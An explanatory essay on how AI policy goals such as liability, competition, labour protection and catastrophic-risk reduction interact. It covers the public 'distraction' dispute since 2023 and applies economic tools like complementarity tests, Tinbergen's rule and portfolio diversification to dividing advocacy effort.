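# Pursuing Several AI Policy Goals at Once: Compatibility, Public Attention and Coalitions

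## The dispute over which AI problems deserve attention

AI policy is the set of laws, standards and public programmes through which governments try to shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. People who work on AI policy disagree about its goals, which are the outcomes lawmakers want from a rule or programme, but four goals come up repeatedly. Lawmakers pursue these goals through measures, which are specific rules, institutions or programmes.

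Liability means that whoever builds or deploys an AI system pays when it injures someone. A typical measure is strict liability, under which the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Consumer groups, plaintiffs' lawyers and digital rights organisations press for it.

Competition policy aims to stop a few firms from controlling the markets for AI models, chips and computing power. The standard measure is merger review, which lets an authority block a large cloud company from buying a promising AI developer. Antitrust lawyers, smaller developers and critics of corporate power advocate competition policy. An October 2026 account, listed among the press mentions of the research group AI Now Institute, describes the crowd at a "People's AI Assembly" cheering Lina Khan, a former US antitrust chief.

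Labour protection covers jobs, pay and working conditions. For example, a film studio might have to get an actor's consent and pay them before using their digital replica. Trade unions are its main advocates.

The fourth goal is to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or a comparable disaster. One measure is to require developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous abilities before release and let outside auditors check the results. Groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI campaign for this goal, as do many scientists who helped create the technology.

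These constituencies overlap. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. Public debate nonetheless tends to treat the first three goals as competing with the fourth. The first three mostly concern present harms, meaning the damage AI already does through discrimination, fraud, unsafe products and lost jobs. The distraction claim is that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harms, or the reverse.

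### How the quarrel became public in 2023

Researchers already disagreed about which AI problems deserve attention when few outsiders cared. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) described open hostility between people who studied current systems and people who studied far more advanced ones. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop (reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

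The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", and four of that paper's authors promptly objected. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their statement at length. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says regulators should instead work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

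In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google and warned of the dangers of digital intelligence. When CNN asked him about earlier whistleblowers, he said Gebru's concerns were less "existential" than his own. Gebru and other women and non-binary technology experts responded in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). They wrote that the present risk is existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum, or for a person whom a biased system cuts off from financial services. A week later Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to focus on today's problems rather than science fiction.

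On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it "crucial" to address the harms that people already suffer, which critics seldom mention. The next day, the website fast.ai published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which argued that if industry leaders truly thought present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

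In a June editorial quoted in the philosopher Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors also suggested that fear of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, focused on the most advanced systems. More than a hundred organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, protested in an open letter to the prime minister that the summit excluded the workers and communities AI already affects. Some industry guests also questioned the summit's focus. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the research paper behind modern chatbots, described mass-produced misinformation as the more immediate danger in *AI doomsday warnings a distraction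 from the danger it already poses*.

### The distraction claim and its versions

In the strongest version of the claim, officials, reporters and funders have limited time and money, and AI companies can reach them most easily. When those companies talk about future machines that might end humanity, the argument goes, officials respond with measures aimed at those machines. Nothing changes for the products already on sale, and the companies look responsible.

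Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued this most fully in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by algorithmic management software. They contrasted these harms with what Washington had obtained from AI executives in the summer of 2023, a handful of voluntary commitments that they called toothless. They argued that corporate research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their case rested partly on a low estimate of what language models can do (they compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls), which has held up poorly. A model's abilities don't determine whether talk of extinction draws regulators away from wage theft, but they do affect whether such a shift would be a mistake.

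People who make the distraction claim have several different losses in mind, and evidence about one may be worthless for another.

In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists complain that predictions of distant disaster distract the public from current problems. Survey experiments can test whether such predictions lead fewer people to worry about present harms.

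The signatories of the May 2023 open letter wrote that technology executives and their publicity departments had for too long defined how the media report the risks of AI. Their complaint was partly about which experts reporters call, so it could be justified even if the coverage never changed any reader's opinion.

Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that existential risk draws funding and talented students away from work on social harms, and they add that people on the other side dispute the imbalance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, guesses that those who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. Even an exact figure would not show whether that money was diverted from work on social harms, because a donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic preparedness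 and given nothing to work on biased algorithms.

Legislative time is scarce because a parliament passes only so many bills in a session. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* names Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji as critics who accuse safety advocates in Washington of pushing speculative risks at the expense of problems like algorithmic bias. An analyst at Brookings argued in 2025 that, with resources shrinking, policymakers should spend most of their time on the more urgent risks but still understand existential risk.

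The last version holds that talk of existential risk gives companies cover, which could be true even if attention were not scarce. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever executives privately believe, such talk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious, since the latest warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was spreading across party lines. Gebru, in an interview with Amy Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), instead sees a ploy for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that bind it. She argues that companies should face liability under existing law. A firm that wants no rules and a firm that wants rules only large firms can meet will lobby for different bills, so proof of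 one motive is not proof of the other. Critics on the opposite wing also make the capture charge. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen warned of a cartel of government-approved AI vendors and concluded that everyone should build AI as fast as possible.

Companies can use either current or future AI problems to draw attention away from the other. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said policymakers should set aside "speculative future risks" and look at current problems such as how to label AI-generated content. Transformer, whose writer belongs to the safety community and so has a stake in the dispute, sees this as a sign that the industry benefits from the dispute itself.

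Marcus adds that each new prophecy of doom brings in more venture capital, which makes the AI companies more powerful, but there is little evidence for this. Lennard notes that AI shares fell during the September 2026 warnings, although a few days of share prices are also weak evidence about venture funding.

### The complaint in the other direction

People who work on catastrophic risk have a similar grievance. Some of them argue that if AI systems may escape human control, a policy that deals only with algorithmic bias is like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Bristow and colleagues report this comparison, along with the complaint that critics use words like "fearmongering" in place of arguments.

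Price supplied the argument that the deck-chair comparison lacks. A first version appeared in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) within a month of the *Nature* editorial. Price and Connelly argue that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions such as emergency departments already work this way. They admit many patients who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is far worse than wasting a bed. With AI, Price reasons, wrongly dismissing a real danger could kill eight billion people, so those who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof. Price bases a rough ceiling for acceptable risk on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights.

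One objection is that the same reasoning would let anyone halt anything by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities under discussion are far from tiny. They have not shrunk since. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whom Marcus quotes, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The remaining dispute is over whether such estimates are informative. Marcus accepts that many people at AI companies sincerely believe them, but doubts that technical skill gives anyone much insight into how the wider world would respond.

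Price's principle is enough to answer an editorial that told people to stop talking. It does not settle how a legislature should divide its time between extinction and wage theft. Price does not claim that it does, and recommends that the same community handle both. Most people who warn of catastrophe do not ask for silence about present harms either. Brauner and Chan (2023), for example, state in the full title of *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that such risks are no reason to stop talking about present harms.

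### Why the usual labels mislead

Writers often call the two sides "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone showed that this pair of words runs together four separate choices:

- Capabilities: does the researcher study the AI systems of today, or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects arrive soon, or far in the future?
- Certainty: do researchers understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
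- Extremity: does the researcher consider harms of every size, or give priority to the very largest?

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree. They are linked, since anyone who looks for the largest harms will usually have to tolerate more speculation, but some important problems are near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, an algorithm already in use can entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, so its capabilities are near-term but its impact is long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such cases, and whatever might happen in five to ten years, because neither label fits them.

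The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a survey of experts showing that superhuman AI was not imminent, but Bostrom's argument had never assumed that it was. They actually disagreed over whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything. The labels have also become less accurate over time. Hubinger's "long-term" risk falls within ten years, while discrimination, the standard "near-term" problem, will probably last much longer.

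Sorting people into two camps works no better, although Bristow and colleagues do find real differences behind the stereotypes. People disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. They also disagree about whether to protect the greatest number, including future generations, or to put first those who already bear the heaviest burdens. But a person can give priority to the worst off and also fear losing control of AI. Many people in the debate have other motives, and Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) lists business revenue and national security among them. Marcus fits neither camp. He considers extinction by 2030 absurd and the concentration of power in AI companies highly dangerous, yet he credits a bestselling book on extinction with getting people to take AI risk seriously.

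In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development. By the end of the month, Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) had joined Lennard and Marcus in arguing for attention to present harms. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over the proposal. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future distrusted the executives as much as Lennard did, and demanded strict regulation both to hold companies accountable for harm already done and to prevent future harm.

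## When two policy goals are compatible

Fight for the Future's demand makes sense only if progress against present harm does not come at the expense of preventing future harm, or the reverse. The case for believing so has four premises:

1. Achieving one goal does not rule out achieving another. To refute this, a critic would have to show that no realistic future contains both.
2. The measures that advance one goal do not, on balance, set back another. A single bad bill would not refute this. A pattern would, if the measures that work for one goal usually damaged the other and nobody could find replacements at a bearable cost.
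3. Attention, money and legislative time spent on one goal do not simply come out of another's share. This is false if gains for one goal regularly bring losses of about the same size for the other.
4. People who rank the goals differently can act on all this without undermining each other. This is false if one side can usually get its way only by blocking or discrediting the other.

If all four premises are true, advocates have no general reason to see one another's success as a loss, though they may have specific reasons in some cases. For example, a union can favour safety tests for AI models but oppose a testing bill that takes away its members' right to sue.

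One can accept some of the premises and doubt others. Price, who wants one community to handle both kinds of risk, concedes that dividing resources between them is a real issue, though he expects a unified field to use fewer resources on needless specialisation. On cooperation, Stix and Maas cautioned in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that the split between near-term and long-term camps might not be the only obstacle to their influence on policy.

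### Ends, means and resources

Two goals are in a conflict of ends when achieving one makes the other impossible. In a conflict of means, the two outcomes could coexist, but a measure that promotes one damages the other. Goals compete for resources when they need the same limited money, staff or time. A pair of goals can have any one of these problems without the other two.

Suppose one group wants nobody ever to build an AI more capable than humans, and another wants to build one as soon as it is safe. At most one group can get its way, so their ultimate aims conflict. Yet both might support the same law today, such as one requiring AI laboratories to report accidents. They might also have different donors, and so not compete for money.

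In energy policy, two goals can conflict because of the means chosen to pursue them. *Mapping interactions between the sustainable development goals* (Nilsson, Chisholm and colleagues, 2018) compares Sweden and Denmark, neighbouring countries that want more renewable power. Sweden can expand hydropower, which affects rivers and lakes. Denmark cannot, and builds wind farms, which affect land and sea instead. Clean energy and healthy rivers can coexist, and a government might have money for both, but whether they clash depends on the kind of power station it builds.

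Two policy goals can compete for resources without conflicting in any other way. For example, a legislature might be considering a bill against deepfake pornography and a bill that requires developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither law would weaken the other, but if the responsible committee has time for only one more hearing before the session ends, one of the bills will have to wait.

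The remedy depends on the kind of conflict. Better drafting can resolve a conflict of means, and a longer session can give a crowded committee more time, but neither will help two groups that want incompatible futures. Howlett and Rayner (2013) use a similar vocabulary for policy design in *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation*. They call goals coherent if they can logically coexist, tools consistent if they reinforce rather than undermine each other, and goals and tools congruent if they all work in the same direction. These criteria don't cover competition for legislative time, such as when two well-designed bills need the same hearing.

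Conflicts of means are common, partly because governments tend to add new measures to old ones without an overall plan. A clash between two existing laws is therefore weak evidence that their goals are incompatible.

### Whether the four outcomes can coexist

The premise about ends needs a standard of compatibility, and moral philosophers have debated a similar standard for moral codes. On the traditional view, a code is inconsistent if any situation, real or imagined, would prevent a person from obeying all of it. The usual example is someone who promised to return weapons to their owner and then learns that the owner means to hurt innocent people. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus thought this standard far too strict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus*. Even a code with a single principle can fail it, because a person may owe the same thing to two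 people and be able to give it to only one. By that standard, liability for AI harm would be inconsistent with itself, since a bankrupt developer cannot pay two victims in full.

Barcan Marcus proposed instead that a code is consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people can meet all its demands. She thought that an unmet demand still holds when circumstances force a choice, and that people have a duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that such choices come up less often. This duty is good advice for legislators, but her test of consistency is too lenient for policy goals because the possible circumstances include a world with unlimited money. A more useful test is whether governments could achieve the outcomes at the same time, using institutions and technology they could plausibly have.

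The four goals of AI policy pass this test. In one plausible future, developers pay for the injuries they cause, several firms compete, workers have a say in how employers use AI, and outside experts test the most powerful models and can stop their release. Commercial aviation already comes close to meeting similar goals. Airlines compensate injured passengers and compete on fares, many of their pilots belong to unions, and regulators keep fatal accidents rare. The parallel is imperfect because two companies build most large airliners, which limits competition. Aviation regulators have also learned a great deal from crashes, whereas the worst AI accident might leave no survivors to learn from it.

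Some people believe that any superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so the only future they consider safe is one in which nobody builds it. That future could still include liability, labour protection and a competitive market in weaker systems.

The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to protecting the oceans, are a useful comparison because researchers have scored their interactions systematically. Teams of experts rated how progress on one target affects progress on another, from +3 ("indivisible", where one automatically delivers the other) to −3 ("cancelling", where one automatically harms the other). The Stockholm Environment Institute's *A guide to SDG interactions* gives the results for food, health, energy and oceans. The teams judged 238 of 316 interactions positive, 66 negative and 12 neutral, and they found no fundamental incompatibilities.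 The scores are expert judgements, and governments had adopted the goals as a package, which probably excluded the most obvious conflicts. Even so, about a fifth of the interactions were negative, so goals that are compatible overall can still hinder each other quite often.

Nilsson and colleagues add that whether two goals help or hinder each other can change over time and with the quality of government. A marine reserve gives fish a place to breed, which helps coastal communities feed themselves, but a badly managed one may shut poor people out of their fishing grounds, especially in the first years.

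Compatible goals become incompatible when someone insists on maximizing one of them. A person who wants the lowest possible risk of catastrophe must object to every powerful model, including any that competition policy would help a small firm build. Price's rough ceiling for acceptable risk, however, leaves room for other goals once the risk is below it. Some aims outside the four are incompatible in any form, such as a moratorium and Andreessen's wish to build AI as fast as possible.

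### A test for complements and substitutes

Even when two outcomes can coexist, the measures that serve them may help each other, overlap or interfere. Economists have an exact test. Let V be the value of the results, after costs, so that V(A only) is the value when a government adopts measure A without measure B. The two measures are complements if

V(both) − V(A only) > V(B only) − V(neither)

Measures A and B are substitutes if B adds less when A is already in place than it adds by itself.

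Suppose that on some scale a duty to let outside auditors test AI models is worth 3, a liability rule is worth 4, and having neither is worth 0. If the audits produce evidence that injured people can use in court, the two measures together might be worth 10. If audits and lawsuits mostly catch the same faulty products, the pair might be worth only 5. If a company that passes a lax audit becomes immune from lawsuits, the pair might be worth 2, less than either measure alone.

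| Value of both | What B adds to A | What B adds alone | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | Complements |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | Independent |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Substitutes, but still worth having together |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | Conflict |

ASubstitute policies can both be worth adopting, though people often mistake them for rivals. Where the pair is worth 5, an advocate who has already won audits still gains 2 from a liability rule. The last row is the only case in which adopting one side's measure makes the other side's harmful.

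Terminology adds to the confusion. *Beyond the "Tinbergen Rule" in Policy Design* (del Rio and Howlett, 2013) gives each of two instruments a value of 1 and classifies pairs by their combined value. It uses "synergy" for a total above 2 and "full complementarity" for exactly 2, which the table lists as independent. A total between 1 and 2 is a "weak conflict", even though a government is still better off with both instruments than with one. A total below 1 is a "strong conflict".

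Mohnen and Röller (2003), in *Complementarities in Innovation Policy*, applied the same kind of inequality to European firms. They had no data on government policies, so they used four obstacles that policy can affect: lack of finance, lack of skilled staff, lack of partners for cooperation, and regulation. If four measures are each either on or off, a researcher must check 24 inequalities to show that they are all complements, because each of the six pairs has to pass under all four settings of the other two. Anyone who claims that four measures, one for each AI policy goal, all reinforce one another is therefore claiming that all 24 inequalities hold.

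Mohnen and Röller found that whether two policies were complements depended on the pair and on whether the aim was to get firms to innovate at all or to get innovative firms to do more. The same problem is likely in AI policy, where people disagree about which outcomes matter. Audits and merger review might be complements when the outcome is the number of accidents but substitutes when it is the number of competitors, so two people could agree on every fact and still classify the pair differently.

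### Tinbergen's rule and the hope for one law

The economist Jan Tinbergen studied how governments can hit several numerical targets, such as a level of employment and a trade balance, with instruments they control, such as tax rates. Tinbergen's rule is that independent targets generally need at least as many independent instruments. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, derived the rule by taking the targets as known and solving for the instruments, the reverse of the usual economic problem. A government with too few instruments has a contradictory policy. If it has more than it needs, many settings will work, and it must specify its targets more exactly to choose among them.

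Suppose a government wants to cut accidents by exactly 7 units and raise compensation for victims by exactly 6. Its only instrument is an audit programme of size z, which cuts accidents by 2z and raises compensation by z. The accident target requires a programme of size 3.5 and the compensation target one of size 6, so no single programme hits both. Now the government adds a liability rule of strength w, which cuts accidents by w and raises compensation by 3w. It has to solve two equations:

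2z + w = 7

z + 3w = 6

The answer is z = 3 and w = 1. Each instrument here affects both targets, so the rule does not mean that every goal needs a separate law. But the instruments must affect the targets in different proportions. If the liability rule cut accidents by 2w and raised compensation by w, its effects would be in the same proportion as those of the audits, and the government would again be unable to meet both targets.

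Tinbergen's targets are exact numbers, but most advocates of AI regulation want *at least* a certain amount of safety or compensation. One measure can therefore serve several goals if it moves all of them in the right direction. For example, an audit programme of size 6 cuts accidents by 12 and raises compensation by 6, and advocates would not object to the extra safety. A measure that sets one goal back is not enough on its own. If the cost of audits drove small developers out of business, a government that also cared about competition would need a second instrument, perhaps grants for small firms.

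del Rio and Howlett think the rule has little use outside the simplest cases. In its simplest form, one tool for each goal, it assumes a designer who can choose freely from a large toolbox, whereas real policies emerge from bargaining among departments and levels of government. Tinbergen had fewer illusions than some of his followers. He wrote that complicated systems of economic policy "will almost invariably be a mixture of instruments". Tinbergen also recognised that the aims a designer receives may contradict each other, and in that case extra instruments are no help.

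Someone also has to draft, pass and enforce each extra instrument. If a legislature resolves a conflict of means by adding a second law, the two goals may then compete for its time.

### Whether worries about AI help each other

Worries can also be complements or substitutes, since concern about one danger may make people more or less receptive to warnings about another. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the claim that talk of superintelligence distracts from other AI problems with similar arguments about other causes. Some readers had defended the economist Daron Acemoglu by suggesting that the public has limited interest in AI and that talk of superintelligence uses it up.

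Alexander replied that almost nobody reasons this way about anything else. Outrage about police brutality makes it easier to believe that officers fake evidence, and vice versa, so people do not say we should worry about one instead of the other. Nor do they tell campaigners against nuclear war to worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead, although that comparison also sets a speculative disaster against a smaller present one. Unrelated worries compete only in the sense that vineyards and space programmes compete for land and labour. Alexander concluded that it would be odd if near-term and long-term AI risk were the only two concerns that substitute for each other.

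He found one partial exception, an article that urged funders to spend on support for disabled people instead of research into cures. In that case, the money for both might come from a single agency or charity. By contrast, he thought that donors who fear superintelligence are not choosing between the two kinds of AI risk.

Alexander's comparisons show that people seldom complain about such trade-offs, but not that the trade-offs don't exist. He suggests that supporters of different causes may have a "gentleman's agreement" not to attack each other. He also leaves out legislative time, which even unrelated causes have to share.

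Worries about AI can be expected to reinforce each other for a simpler reason. A person who learns of a new danger from a technology will rarely decide that its other dangers are smaller, and may trust its makers less. Some people who fear catastrophe conclude that one worry about AI usually doesn't distract from another, but they allow several exceptions. They note that politicians can focus on only a few things at once, and that an opponent who hears five arguments may attack the weakest and ignore the rest. They also accept that a fixed budget for reducing harm forces a choice, and that some fixes for today's systems will stop working as the systems become more capable.

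They see the sharpest conflicts between measures against different catastrophic risks. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands may make it harder for terrorists to misuse, but it also gives those few people a great deal of power. Measures against one catastrophe can therefore make another more likely, whereas measures against catastrophe and measures against everyday harms rarely undermine each other in this way.

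A common objection is that pursuing one goal may help another, but not the reverse. In survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms, but this does not show that concern about present harms leaves concern about catastrophe intact. The objection also applies to policy measures. A halt to the development of more powerful AI would also give governments time to deal with bias and unemployment. But someone who considers bias the main problem may be content to fix it and let development continue, and may draw money and talented people away from work on catastrophe.

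The inequality for complements cannot detect this asymmetry, because it puts all outcomes on one scale and gives the same result whichever measure comes first. To find it, a researcher has to check separately how each side's measures affect the other side's goal. Nilsson and colleagues give electricity access and education as an example of a one-way relation.

Still, work on present harms may serve the goals of people who fear catastrophe better than the objection implies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can worsen other existential risks, even if nobody builds an AI that escapes human control. The paper proposes mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are.

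## Dividing effort among several goals

Goals that help each other still draw on the same donors, staff and committee hearings, so someone has to decide how to divide them. Portfolio reasoning means choosing a set of efforts for their combined effect instead of judging each one alone. It often leads to putting some resources into a goal that nobody involved considers the most important.

The usual reason to divide effort among several goals is diminishing returns. The first lawyer a charity hires to work on AI liability takes the most promising case, and the tenth takes a case that the other nine passed over. A donor choosing where to spend next therefore cares about the marginal return, which is the extra good that the next unit of money, time or attention will do. This return can be low even for a vital goal if many people already work on it.

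Suppose a foundation has 100 units of effort. Spending x units on goal A does 10√x of good, and spending y units on goal B does 5√y, so equal amounts always do twice as much good on A. If the foundation puts everything into A, it achieves 10√100 = 100. But the last units it spends on A add little, and the first units on B would add a lot. The marginal returns are the slopes of the two curves:

A: 5/√x

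B: 2.5/√y

The foundation can gain by moving effort towards the goal with the steeper slope until the two slopes are equal. This happens when 5/√x = 2.5/√y, which means x = 4y, or 80 units for A and 20 for B. That split is worth 89.4 + 22.4, or about 111.8. An even split is worth 106.1, which is still more than putting all the effort into A.

Now suppose other people have already spent 90 units on A and 10 on B. The next unit does good at a rate of about 0.53 on A and 0.79 on B, so a newcomer should give to B, even though A matters more. Similarly, someone who cares most about preventing catastrophe might do more good by funding work on wage theft, or the reverse, depending on what everyone else funds.

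Nobody appears to have measured these curves for AI policy. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly guessed that for causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Returns diminish more slowly on a square-root curve, where ten times the money does 3.2 times the good. With Karnofsky's curve, the best split in the example would be about 73 to 27.

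The guess is old, and the sums have grown since. Karnofsky co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its chief executive estimated in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that donors enriched by Anthropic and OpenAI might give away some $40 billion a year. Money may then stop being the scarce resource. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year because a funder could not hire enough people to investigate proposals. In that situation, the good done per hour of a grantmaker's time matters most, and ranking projects by good done per dollar may mislead.

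Some large funders try to equalise marginal returns. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026) used this reasoning to explain a big transfer to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Each organisation has a bar, the least good per dollar it will accept. If the bars differ, moving money towards the higher one does more good with the same money. Coefficient Giving expected more money in the coming years, so it halved its own bar, to the equivalent of saving a year of healthy life for $100. Global health has a common unit that makes this comparison possible, but AI policy has no agreed way to compare an outside audit of a model with a successful prosecution for wage theft.

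### When it pays to concentrate

Spreading effort gains nothing if returns are constant. If each unit of effort does 2 units of good on A and 1 on B, the foundation should put all 100 units into A and get 200, compared with 150 from an even split. Karnofsky thinks cash transfers to the world's poor have nearly constant returns, presumably because the next recipient is about as poor as the last.

If returns to effort are increasing, splitting effort between goals achieves less in total than concentrating it on one. Suppose x units of effort on either of two goals achieve x²/100, perhaps because a team's members learn from each other. Then 100 units on one goal achieve 100, but 50 units on each achieve only 25 per goal, or 50 in total.

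Thresholds are most familiar from legislative campaigns, where a bill that falls two votes short does not pass. If two campaigns each need 60 units of resources to win, a foundation with 100 units loses both by splitting them evenly, but can win one by giving it 60. If other groups have already put 20 units into each campaign, each needs only 40 more, so the foundation can win both with 80.

In practice nobody knows where the threshold lies, which weakens the case for concentration. If a campaign might need anything from 0 to 100 units, with every figure equally likely, each unit adds one percentage point to its chance of winning. The expected number of wins is then one, however the foundation divides its money. But if each campaign needs at least 40 units and might need up to 100, an even split gives each a one-in-six chance, whereas giving all the money to one campaign guarantees that it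 wins.

Many real efforts probably combine these patterns, with a threshold at the start and diminishing returns later. Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with help from one to three colleagues, and expected rapidly diminishing returns from further staff. A group of four should therefore usually pick one goal, while a foundation with a hundred staff can pursue several.

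### Doubt about which worldview is right

Diminishing returns would be a reason to spread effort even for a donor who was certain about everything. Karnofsky's worldview diversification is for uncertain donors, and it means putting substantial resources behind each worldview they find highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving.

Karnofsky's example compares malaria prevention with campaigns to free hens from cages. By estimates at the time, $100 could save a year of human life, and one cent could buy the equivalent of a year of hen life. The hen campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of hen life is worth as much as a year of human life, but no good if chickens do not suffer in a way that matters. People in AI policy face a similar choice between helping the greatest number and helping the worst off.

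However, doubt alone does not justify spreading money across several causes. With constant returns, a donor who gives a 10% chance to the view that hen campaigns are 10,000 times better than the alternatives should treat them as about 1,000 times better in expectation, and fund nothing else. Karnofsky accepts this logic but still defends spreading, partly because returns diminish. For example, if one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, a donor who puts one unit of funding behind each gets 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. If ten units behind the best worldview do only twice as much good as one, putting everything there gets 10.

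Karnofsky's other argument works without a common scale of value. People with different values, negotiating before any of them knew who would be rich, might agree that whoever ends up with vastly more money will fund everyone's favourite causes up to the point of strongly diminishing returns. Judged by their own values, the rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved, and the others would gain far more. No such negotiation took place, so a donor can fairly ask why its result should bind anyone. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) developed the idea into separate "buckets" of money for different worldviews. The size of each bucket would depend on how plausible the worldview is, how much is at stake on that view, and what its holders would have agreed to as fair.

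Karnofsky recommends the practice for large funders, but sees no point in it for an individual who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is best. Ten years later, Coefficient Giving's leaders still disagree about how much it adds. One sees modest extra value in GiveWell's safer grants as a form of worldview diversification, while another thinks comparing the funding bars already accounts for that value.

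### Aversion to risk

Investors diversify for a different reason: to avoid large losses. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) considered the rule that an investor should maximise expected return. He showed that, under this rule, a diversified portfolio is never better than putting all the money into whatever has the highest expected return. Since sensible people do diversify, Markowitz rejected the rule and proposed that investors want a high expected return and a low variance, which is the average squared distance between the actual return and the expected one.

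For two assets, with a share w in A and the rest in B, the variance is

V = w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_B

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two returns, which measure how widely each varies, and ρ is the correlation between them, from −1 to 1. Suppose both standard deviations are 10 and the investor puts half the money in each asset. The formula then becomes V = 50 + 50ρ. If the two assets always rise and fall together, ρ is 1 and the variance is 100, the same as for either asset alone. If they are unrelated, the variance is 50, and if they always move in opposite directions, it is zero.

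The number of holdings therefore matters less than how closely they are linked. Markowitz pointed out that sixty railway securities are less diversified than a mixture of railways, mines, utilities and factories, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. An advocacy group that backs an audit bill, a liability bill and a worker-protection bill in the same state runs a similar risk, because one federal law that overrode state AI laws could wipe out all three. A union contract that limits how an employer may use AI would be a better hedge.

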